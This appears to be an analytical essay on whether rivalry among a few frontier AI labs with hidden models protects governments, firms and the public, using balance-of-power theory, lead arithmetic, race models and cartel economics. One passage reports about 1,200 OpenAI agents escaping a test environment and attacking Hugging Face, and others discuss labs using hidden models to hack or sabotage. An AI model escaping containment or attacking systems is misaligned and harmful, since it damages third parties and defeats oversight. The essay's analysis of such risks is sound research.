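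Nuclear-armed powers have avoided all-out war with each other through deterrence, because each expects that attacking another would bring a devastating reply. This doesn't require equal arsenals. Britain and France deter much larger powers with a few hundred warheads each. Nine states have nuclear weapons and more than 180 do not. Some states without them, such as Japan and most members of NATO, rely on the United States' promise to defend them. Others have relied on nuclear weapons being of little use for occupying a country. The Vietnamese and the Afghans, for example, outlasted opponents who had thousands of them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the political backlash that the next state to use one would face also helps protect states without them.

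Deterrence between strong states can also reduce the help that weaker states receive. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, the United States did not intervene, partly to avoid war with another nuclear power. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine's supporters sent weapons and money but kept their own troops out, again because of the danger of nuclear war.

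In these cases, the weaker parties were safest when a strong state had its own reason to protect them, or when they could make conquest too burdensome for an attacker. Equal power among the strong states was not enough to protect the weaker ones. It made no difference to Cracow, and it gave Poland's neighbours a reason to divide Poland.

### Five equal labs

Suppose five labs have equally strong internal models and release none of them. Everyone else, including governments, uses models one generation older, which score about 8 points lower on Epoch's index. Suppose also that labs with equally strong models can defend themselves against each other, so none can break into another's systems or sabotage its work. The table applies each meaning of "balance of power" to the labs alone and then to the labs together with everyone else.

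| Meaning of "balance of power" | Labs only | Labs and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities are evenly distributed | Yes | No |
| No member can dominate all the others | Yes | Yes, if the other labs would resist |
| No member can dominate any other | Yes | Only if a generation's lead is too small |
| Members balance by building up or allying | Yes | Possible, but expensive for outsiders |
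| Office-holders answer to the governed | No | Only through ordinary law |
| Nobody is exposed to another's unchecked will | Yes, unless several labs combine | Only if a generation's lead is too small or the law is effective |

The even distribution among the labs is an assumption, and it applies only to their models. The labs could still differ in money, computing power or political connections. Outsiders also have resources the index doesn't measure, above all the legal and physical power of states.

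A lab with a one-generation lead dominates outsiders only if the lead lets it do something to them that they cannot prevent. Anthropic had about that much of a lead over its own customers in the spring of 2026, and it plainly did not rule them. A bank's software, though, might contain a flaw that a lab's internal model can find and the bank's older model cannot. The lab could then break in, and the bank would be relying on the lab's restraint, its fear of prosecution, or both. If the lab would escape legal punishment, perhaps because nobody could trace the attack, it dominates the bank in Pettit's sense even if it never uses the flaw. How many outsiders are in that position depends on how much more each generation can do than the last, which the thought experiment doesn't specify.

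The labs would be balancing in Waltz's sense. A lab that buys more chips because its rivals have done so is balancing internally, and two labs that share a model to catch up with a third are balancing externally. But this balancing may leave outsiders worse off. Each of the five labs has to improve its internal model to stay level with the others, and if none of them releases anything, the competition that preserves the balance among them also widens the gap between their internal models and the public ones.

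Outsiders could balance too. A government could build its own lab, which would take years and a great deal of money, ally with one of the five labs, or play them off against one another. Šedivý recalls the Persian governor Tissaphernes, who made agreements with both sides in the Peloponnesian War to keep the Greeks evenly matched. A large buyer of AI services could similarly give its contracts to whichever lab was falling behind. This strategy suits a government with a big budget much better than a hospital, and the government would have to know which lab was behind.

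The constitutional meaning is the one that most clearly doesn't fit the labs. The public can't dismiss a lab's chief executive, though directors and shareholders can. Customers can take their business elsewhere, which is a real check on the models a lab sells but a weaker one on what it does with a model it doesn't sell, especially if that model makes enough money or does enough research for the lab to need fewer customers. The labs' ambitions also lack the connection to public rights that Madison wanted. A senator who resists the president is defending a power that the constitution gave the Senate for the public's benefit, whereas a lab that resists a rival is defending its market share. The lab's resistance can still help the public, for example if it cuts prices or exposes a rival's misconduct, but no arrangement exists to ensure that it does.

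Madison saw another safeguard in having many separate interests in a society. A majority that wants to oppress the rest rarely forms there, because so many different groups would have to agree. He feared for the rights of minorities in an independent Rhode Island because one faction could too easily form a majority in such a small community. On Madison's reasoning, five labs are far too few, though five may have been the ideal number for eighteenth-century diplomats. The five labs are also in the same business, hire from the same pool of researchers and want much the same things from governments, so an agreement among them would need far less compromise than one among five randomly chosen parts of society.

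### Allies to choose from

An optimist can accept all of this and still prefer five labs to one. If a single lab had a model that nobody else could match, outsiders would have nowhere else to turn. With five, a lab would have to overcome the other four to become the sole ruler. Outsiders mistreated by one lab can go to another, and because every lab knows this, each has to offer reasonable terms. On this view, the weaker parties don't need power of their own as long as the strong compete for their support.

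The claim about a single ruler is right and is a serious point in favour of having several labs. A dictatorship that controlled the only advanced AI could be very hard to reverse, whereas a balance among five labs leaves room for mistakes and later improvement. Five labs would also satisfy the weaker reading of Vattel's definition, in which no member can dominate all the others, and that is worth having. Pettit's framework gives the reply some support too, because domination comes in degrees. A worker with five possible employers is less at the mercy of any one of them than a worker with only one, even if all five are much richer than she is.

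The claim about allies is weaker. Belgium found protectors because a great power would have suffered from its loss. Poland had a treaty with a great power, but that ally joined the attack once it could gain more by doing so. So an outsider with several strong parties to choose from still needs at least one that would lose more if the outsider were harmed than it could gain by sharing the proceeds. This is often true for a paying customer, because another lab would want the business. It is less often true for people who buy nothing, or for harms spread thinly across everyone, such as a general loss of privacy or political influence. Labs can also divide markets and government contracts more easily than kings could divide provinces, although customers, unlike provinces, can sometimes choose to leave.

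An alliance with a lab also leaves the outsider dependent. In the thought experiment the labs keep their best models to themselves, so an allied lab would have to use its model on the outsider's behalf or grant it access. The lab could stop doing either at any time. A ministry that defends its networks with one lab's help is safer from the other four labs but more exposed to that one. Competition limits how far that lab can exploit its position, but only while other labs would offer better terms and the ministry could switch before it suffered serious damage. If the labs agreed not to compete for such clients, the ministry could no longer switch.

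The reply therefore shows that five labs are probably safer than one, but outsiders remain much less secure than the labs. The optimists' full conclusion also requires labs to have lasting reasons to defend outsiders against other labs, and their assumed equal strength doesn't give them any.

### Where labs differ from states

The historical cases involve states, and labs differ from states in ways that mostly favour the outsiders. A lab has no territory or army. It depends on other people for electricity, chips and bank accounts, and its staff are free to resign. Most importantly, a lab is subject to law. A bank can sue a lab that breaks into its systems, and a prosecutor can charge the people responsible, whereas Poland had no court in which it could sue Prussia in 1772. Waltz's theory is about actors with no authority above them, so it applies to labs only to the extent that governments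 lack effective control over them.

If outsiders in the thought experiment are secure, the main reason is probably that governments protect them through the law, which they would do with one lab as well as with five. Five labs may be easier to govern than one, since no single company would be indispensable and a regulator could use what each knows about the others. But safety that comes from courts and police is not evidence that rivalry among labs is enough to protect outsiders.

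Legal protection also carries a risk, because a government strong enough to overrule five leading labs could use that strength, or the labs' own models, against its citizens. Simpson (2017) raises the same difficulty in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*. He argues against Pettit that a people must have the power to resist its government to be free from domination, but that a people with this much power could also dominate any individual citizen. If domination comes in degrees, checks are still worth having, but we also have to ask who checks the government. Madison's answer was to combine elections with rival branches and to divide power again between the federal government and the states. Putting the labs under a single official would end their unchecked power by giving unchecked power to that official.

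Some differences between labs and states make the position of outsiders worse than the comparison suggests. Great powers seldom vanish, but a company can go bankrupt or sell itself to a competitor, so five labs could become two without a war or a public decision. A model is also a set of files, so a thief or a disloyal employee could copy the basis of a lab's power, which nobody could do with a state's land or army. Labs also have a harder time measuring their rivals' strength. Frederick the Great could send agents to count Austria's regiments and could see the size of its provinces on a map, but a lab comparing itself with its rivals has to judge from their released models, which may be a generation older than the ones they are using.

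## Whether labs can stay level when their best models are hidden

In May 2026, the four leading American labs' released models were within about two and a half months of one another. The labs became that close while each could study, and often buy, the others' best models. If the labs keep their best models to themselves, they lose some of the ways they have kept up with one another.

### How knowledge passes between labs

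Researchers change employers often and take what they know with them. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce contract clauses that forbid employees to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids an engineer to take code or documents, but she will remember which experiments failed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with little computing power can compete with richer ones. It points out that researchers move in both directions between the two groups, though the rich labs pay better. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff moves therefore probably do more to keep the rich labs level with each other than to help poorer labs catch up.

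Published research now does less to keep the leading labs level, because they rarely publish methods that would improve a frontier model. Chinese developers of open-weight models publish more, and the American labs can read their papers. Outsiders can also sometimes work out a method from very little published detail. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

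Labs also make the same discoveries independently, because they work on similar problems with similar tools. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 every major lab was publishing research on letting a model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. The release showed that the idea worked, and several labs had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one lab's breakthrough convinces the others that it is possible and worth their effort.

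The labs also share suppliers. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, Google supplies its own chips to Anthropic, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of these chips. A better generation of chips therefore reaches several labs at about the same time, if they can pay for it. Chinese labs are an exception because of US export controls, though they can partly get around these by smuggling chips or renting computing power through the cloud.

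Finally, a lab can learn from a rival's product. It can test what the product does well, use it as a tool, or distil it by training on its outputs. Distillation doesn't need much data. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. But the model being trained can't be too small. A distilled version of R1 with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on competition mathematics problems, close to R1's own 79.8%, while a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) put together, so distillation probably wouldn't make up for the difference.

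If a lab never releases a model, rivals can't distil it, test it or use it as a tool unless they steal it, but they can still learn that it exists. Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview without putting the model on sale, which showed other labs that such a model was possible. Had Anthropic not published them, other labs would have had to rely on leaks. Staff moves, shared suppliers and independent discovery still help rivals keep up when models are hidden, although a lab that doesn't know what has worked for its rivals will waste more effort on methods that don't work.

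Losing the ability to distill rivals' best models may matter less than it seems. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, came third on one widely used index, behind only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. The newsletter Interconnects attributes this to Moonshot's skill in scaling up known methods, and argues that distillation from American models contributed only "to a relatively small degree", if at all. Labs with as much compute as OpenAI or Google should need distillation even less. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report also suggest that a lab's ideas can be valuable to a rival that has no access to its model, and a researcher who changes jobs could take many such ideas with her.

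### The arithmetic of a fixed lead

Suppose two labs follow the same law of progress and one trails the other by L months. If the leader's score in month t is f(t), the follower's score is f(t − L). The follower repeats the leader's path L months later, so the lead in months never changes. The gap in capability is f(t) − f(t − L), which equals the leader's average speed over the past L months multiplied by L:

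gap in points = speed in points per month × lead in months

When progress speeds up, the gap in capability can therefore grow even if the lead in months stays fixed. The table applies the formula to a rival lab two months behind and to a public four months behind.

| Speed of progress | Rival two months behind | Public four months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 points a month (the trend since 2024) | 2.5 points | 5 points |
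| About 2.5 points a month (Anthropic in the past year) | 5 points | 10 points |
| 5 points a month (four times the trend) | 10 points | 20 points |

The middle row uses METR's estimate of Anthropic's recent pace, and the bottom row is hypothetical. A generation is worth about 8 points, so at the bottom row's pace a rival two months behind would be more than a generation back, and the public would be two and a half generations back. That rival would be twice as far behind the leader, in points, as the public is in the top row.

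Real gaps are less regular than this. Open-weight models lag by four months, which the formula converts to a gap of 5 points at the trend speed, but Epoch AI measured 8. Labs improve in jumps, so the average gap can differ from the one the average lag implies.

Whether a ten-point gap ends parity depends on what the leader wants to do. A two-month lead is long enough to break into a rival's network, so for that purpose the difference in capability matters most. But building a data centre takes a year or more however good the model is, and the rival would have an equally good model long before the leader finished.

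The fixed lead doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. It holds whether progress is steady, accelerating or slowing down, and if progress stopped altogether the gap in points would close. But it does depend on these assumptions:

- The follower has the same resources at each stage as the leader had at that stage. If it has less compute, it takes longer to cover the same ground and the lead grows.
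- Resources depend on a lab's own progress and not on the calendar. If a new chip or a published method reaches both labs on the same day, the follower gets it at an earlier stage than the leader did, and the lead shrinks.
- Neither lab affects the other. Copying shrinks the lead, and obstruction lengthens it.
- For the public, labs wait equally long before each release. A customer makes no progress of her own towards the next model, so her lag grows or shrinks when the labs change their release policy.

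Modest differences in pace can change a lead within a year. If a follower starts two months behind and needs 25% more time than the leader for the same progress, it takes 15 months to do what the leader did in 12, and the gap grows to five months. If copying lets it make the same progress in 20% less time than the leader, it needs only 9.6 months and catches up within the year. It can't overtake the leader by copying alone, because once they are level there is nothing left to copy.

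### Catching up in cycles

Cloutier and colleagues, who write for the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, think that secrets always get out eventually. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading lab makes an advance and sells the resulting model, and other labs then work out what it did and catch up. To measure how long this takes, Cloutier and colleagues ran open-weight and closed models on benchmarks suited to each era. An open-weight model matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

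They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The reduction in their own figures is somewhat smaller, since half of 8.5 is 4.25, and three eras are very few to establish a trend. They also concede that they still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their benchmarks. Interconnects similarly suspects that popular indexes don't represent the frontier well, and expects open models to remain "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

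Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) gives an example of how fast a follower can move. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese lab Moonshot released a model that rivalled Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Amodei's estimate was about hacking, though, and open-weight models were still at least six months behind on Epoch's cyber index in October, so the release doesn't quite refute him.

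The main difficulty in applying this evidence to hidden models is that every cycle began with a release. The 8.5 months are counted from the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Including the ten months of secrecy before that, followers needed roughly a year and a half. If the leader never released its model, followers would have to match it without ever seeing it.

The cycles also involve followers with much less compute than the leader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are in a better position because each has made its own advances and can test many ideas at once. They often change places on Epoch's index, which is better evidence that they could stay level with their best models hidden, though a lead held in private wouldn't appear on the index.

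### How a leader could pull away

The opposing view is that the first lab to automate AI research will leave the others behind for good. Six of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 worried about such a concentration of power. One former frontier-lab scientist expected a "winner-take-all" dynamic that would give the first company permanent control over the future of AI development. Three participants doubted that a lab could keep its advantage, because staff could move to other labs, spies could steal its research, and others could make the same discoveries independently.

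Automated research doesn't by itself lengthen a lead measured in months. If a rival gets equally good automated researchers two months after the leader, its progress speeds up in the same way, two months later. The capability gap may become enormous in between, but the rival is still two months behind. To lengthen its lead in months, the leader must have something the rival will still lack when it reaches the same stage, or must use the period when the capability gap is large to hold the rival back.

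Compute is the most plausible advantage of this kind. Automated researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a lab with more chips can run more researchers and test more of their ideas. Epoch AI warns that this could widen the capability gap between rich and poor labs even if the compute gap stays the same. Automation could also weaken the most reliable way knowledge spreads between labs, which is researchers leaving to join competitors, because AI systems can't resign. And if AI systems design most of the experiments, an employee who leaves may understand less about how the lab developed its latest model.

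Unequal compute already matters, even without full automation. Epoch AI reports that labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, and that some inventions help more as training runs get larger. Even if a poorer lab knew every detail of a leader's method on the day of release, it would still need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch thinks the gap has changed little so far and is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

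A leader could try to turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one by buying chips. Anthropic has partly done this with its coding tools. It has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since Claude Code's general release in May 2025, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and that money can pay for compute. But Anthropic's lead was in products that customers could buy. A lab that hid its best model would have to raise the money from investors, or use the model to make cheaper products for sale. If its rivals were selling better products, it could end up with less compute than they have.

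It could also obstruct its rivals more directly. It could refuse to sell them its models, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025. It could hire their best researchers, sign exclusive contracts with suppliers, or lobby for rules that favor it. A model much better at hacking would make sabotage possible too, although that would be a crime. Most of these methods require a lot of time or a very large advantage, so they are more dangerous with a lead of a year than with a lead of two months.

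Labs can also choose to let their leads shrink. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on Anthropic's promises to slow down, quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. This is Anthropic's account of its own sacrifice, and outsiders can't check it. It also seems to concern the lead in products, because Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos throughout. The delay could have weakened Anthropic's market position while helping it stay ahead in research.

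*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests a proposal by Amodei that labs should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model internally for AI research. In a forecasting model from AI Futures, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted, delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

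If two labs were level and only one of them waited 60 days before using each new research tool, these figures suggest it would reach superintelligence about four months after the other, a gap about twice as long as each wait. That would be a serious but limited handicap. However, this estimate comes from a single forecasting model, and the gap could be much larger if new AI models improved faster than the forecast assumes, or if the lab that got there first interfered with the other.

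### Whether research is speeding up enough

The best evidence of acceleration in 2026 is METR's study of Anthropic, whose central estimate is roughly double the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Neither explanation implies that Anthropic is pulling ahead of the other labs.

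If the trend of 1.25 points a month is multiplied by METR's lowest figure for acceleration, a two-month lead is worth about 2.8 points. The same lead is worth 3.5 points at the 1.4 figure and 7.3 at the highest. Even at the highest figure, a rival two months behind is within a generation of the leader, but the public's four-month lag is worth 14.5 points, or nearly two generations. The acceleration measured so far therefore matters more for the balance between the labs and the public than for the balance among the labs.

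The source of the acceleration also matters. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, and believes that other causes played a larger part in late 2025. Todd had earlier doubted that AI assistance could explain the jump to Mythos Preview. In a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Staff estimated in the same period that it made them about four times as productive, but an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also questions the figure. It proposes asking employees who have thought carefully about the question, and allowing for low-value tasks that people do only because AI makes them easy.

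In a July 2026 note, METR (2026) estimated how much AI raises the productivity of Anthropic's researchers from the amount of code they write rather than from their opinions. In one simple economic model, if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and code output rises by a factor of 8, productivity rises by a factor of 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the result is between 2.3 and 2.7. These estimates leave out any help with tasks other than coding, but they assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. That assumption may well be too generous, because coding agents easily produce long programs.

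When researchers become 2.8 times as productive, a lab's models improve less than 2.8 times as fast, because ideas still need testing on a limited number of chips. Participants in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues named compute as a possible limit on automated research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR isn't confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

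Some sceptics have had to revise their expectations of how much AI speeds up research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. But staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly as an assistant. AI does not yet do most of the work by itself, which is when unequal compute would matter most.

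Progress has also accelerated before without opening a gap between the leading labs. Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and labs put more effort into reinforcement learning. Other labs adopted those methods within months, partly because they could see and use the resulting models. The current acceleration comes largely from models that rivals can't use. The labs might still stay level because each builds its own research models. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

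### When hidden parity could last

Labs could stay level while hiding their best models if they had similar amounts of compute and could each make the important advances themselves. Staff moves and leaks would help, since a lab that knows what has worked elsewhere can concentrate its efforts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic come closest to meeting these conditions. Labs with a tenth of their compute probably wouldn't keep up for long, especially if they had relied on distillation.

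Even the largest labs could also lose parity while staying the same number of months apart, if automated research sped up progress enough. A two-month lead is modest at the speeds measured in 2026, but at 5 points a month it would be a gap of 10 points, which is more than a generation. To keep the gap at its original 2.5 points, the follower would have to cut its lag from two months to two weeks, which is hardly possible because a single training run takes longer than that.

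It would be most dangerous if research became fully automated while one lab had far more chips than the rest. That lab could run more automated researchers, and its rivals would gain little by hiring its staff and nothing by studying its products. If compute remained evenly spread, a lab that automated research a few weeks late would have a good chance of keeping up, as long as the leader did not use those weeks to act against it.

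## Whether rival labs would restrain one another for the public's benefit

Labs that remain equally powerful could in principle restrain one another. Suppose one of them uses a hidden model against outsiders, for example to read a ministry's email or manipulate a market. A rival would stop this only if its staff could see the danger and were both able and willing to act. If any of these conditions fails, the rivalry does not protect outsiders, however equal the labs are.

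### Seeing the danger

Political scientists have long studied rivals that can't see each other's strength. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when war harms both sides and both should prefer a settlement that gives each at least what it expects from fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger state has a 60% chance of winning it in a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger state then expects 50 from war and the weaker one 30, so both should prefer any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70.

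Fearon argues that states can miss such a settlement because each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it. If the weaker state wrongly believes it has a 70% chance of winning, it will demand at least 60, and no division can satisfy both sides. The stronger state can't correct the mistake just by claiming to be strong, because a weak state would say the same. Proving its strength might mean revealing plans that the other side could counter.

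Hidden models put labs in a similar position, though their conflicts would normally be over staff, customers and regulation. A lab may want to look strong to investors and harmless to regulators, so rivals have reason to doubt what it says about its best model. Fearon's argument suggests that labs would avoid some damaging conflicts if they knew more about one another. But he also describes a problem that information can't solve. A state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't exploit its strength later, so a rival may attack while it still has a chance. A lab that learned a competitor was about to pull ahead would have the same reason to obstruct it early.

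Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman reach a less favourable conclusion about information in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

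Suppose two teams each consider losing the race as bad as a disaster. If they know each other's capability, the leader can choose a safety level only as high as its lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead can choose a safety level of about 0.3 and still beat a rival that takes no precautions. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. If the teams know neither their own capability nor the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to one half.

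Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call it surprising that information increases the danger. In this example, though, the increase comes from teams learning their own capability, which real labs already know. If each team knows only its own capability, the average chance of disaster is two thirds, the same as when it also knows its rival's. Learning the rival's capability mainly changes which races are dangerous. Teams at 0.80 and 0.75 would each choose a safety level of about 0.4 if they knew only their own capability. If they also knew each other's, the leader would cut its safety level to 0.05. The leading American labs' released models are close together in capability, so a close race is the relevant case for them.

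The two arguments are compatible because they are mostly about different kinds of information. A lab that wants to restrain a rival needs to know what the rival is doing with its models and which precautions it takes, but has much less need to know who is ahead. Teams in the race model can't inspect one another's precautions before choosing their own, so the model doesn't show that this kind of openness would be harmful.

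### What two disclosures revealed

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the widest access to hidden models that outside evaluators had yet been given. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. They also gave METR non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about the industry. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could publish, but they had no right to veto the public report.

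Rivals could learn much less from METR's exercise than METR did. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so readers wouldn't know if one had. Participants could redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This may have been wise, because a public ranking could have intensified the race, but a lab that wanted to restrain its most careless competitor couldn't learn from the report which one that was.

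METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these choices. Evaluators that a lab pays directly may face more pressure. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Madison wanted no branch of government to control another's pay, and an evaluator on such a contract would not meet his standard.

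OpenAI has disclosed nearly the opposite kind of information. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) dates the essay to 22 November 2026. The measure is log-perplexity, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a sample of OpenAI's own code. A later model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the later model gave it 47%.

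Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that OpenAI shared a chart including an unreleased model that scores better than GPT-6.2, which told outsiders something about the company's hidden lead. Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. Microsoft followed with a score of 0.819 for its own base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are directly comparable only because Microsoft has access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had not published any figures when thezvi wrote, possibly because of legal restrictions after its share sale.

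These scores leave out most of what a lab does after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although GPT-5.2 came out nearly three years later and is much more capable. The scores also contain no information about what OpenAI uses its models for, so a rival can use them to judge its position in the race but not to detect misconduct.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) lists three accounts of the incident, from METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face, and none from a rival lab. If a lab misused a hidden model entirely within its own systems, it would not leave the traces that an attack leaves on another company's computers, and its rivals would probably depend on an evaluator or a whistleblower to find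 out.

### What a lab could lawfully do

Public criticism is the easiest response, and the heads of labs criticise one another readily. In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that a few companies or people could end up in control of AI, and that those most frightened of it would give up liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, takes this to be a veiled reference to Amodei of Anthropic. Three weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. Both men were interpreting facts that were already public. A lab that makes a new accusation needs evidence first, and listeners may dismiss the accusation as marketing.

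A lab can also go to court, where the other side may have to hand over internal documents. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started the rival lab xAI, sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable mission. But such cases take years, and plaintiffs usually have to show that they were harmed themselves. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1977 that a company suing under antitrust law must show injury from a loss of competition, not just from a competitor's success. So if a lab violated the privacy of millions of people, its rivals might well have no claim.

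A lab can lobby for rules that restrain its rivals without accusing any of them of something specific. Amodei has asked governments to require every frontier lab to give outside evaluators the ongoing access that Anthropic has promised them, which could expose dangers at several labs at once. Il Foglio objects that this also raises rivals' costs, since Anthropic would gain a competitive advantage from its own rule only if the state imposed it on others. Both claims can be true, just as a rule against distillation might improve security while protecting closed models from competition. In July 2026 Anthropic declined to sign an open letter supporting open-weight models. The programmer Simon Willison records that Amodei soon afterwards called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, while the company denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models.

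Hiring gives labs some influence over one another's practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. This can only spread practices that researchers know and care about.

The most dependable pressure on a lab is probably a rival's better product, because the rival can offer one without evidence of wrongdoing or concern for the public. If one company sells an old model at a high price, a rival can take its customers by selling a newer one. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta relies on this mechanism when he argues that labs have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour, since consumers will never buy a dangerous product. His argument doesn't cover models that a lab uses only internally.

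Except for publicity, these methods take months or years, and a lab with a large lead could do a lot of damage within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, describes an extreme case in which one company's AI is so far ahead that only the same AI could protect people from it. Rivals could not help even if they wanted to. Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level as a remedy, but warns that a tighter race leaves them less room to work on safety. The race model has the same problem, because the size of the lead limits how much the leader can put into safety.

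### When equal firms can sustain a cartel

Labs that compete for customers have a reason to undercut one another and to release better models, but they could make more money by agreeing not to. Economists find that such an agreement can last without a court to enforce it if each lab expects to lose more from the agreement's collapse than it would gain by breaking it.

Suppose n equal firms sell the same product and could together earn a monopoly profit π in every period. If they share it, each gets π/n per period. A firm that undercuts the others slightly takes the whole of π for one period. The others then compete as hard as they can, and nobody makes a profit afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one dollar in the next period. Keeping to the agreement is then worth

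π/n + δπ/n + δ²π/n + … = π / (n(1 − δ)).

Cheating is worth π. The agreement holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which gives

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With more firms, each has a smaller share and a stronger temptation to cheat. A period is the time a firm can profit from cheating before the others respond. The table shows the longest response time at which the agreement would still hold, for firms that discount the future at 10% or 50% a year.

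| Number of firms | Minimum discount factor | Longest response time at 10% a year | Longest response time at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 4.3 years | 1 year |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 years | 8.5 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 2.3 years | 6.6 months |

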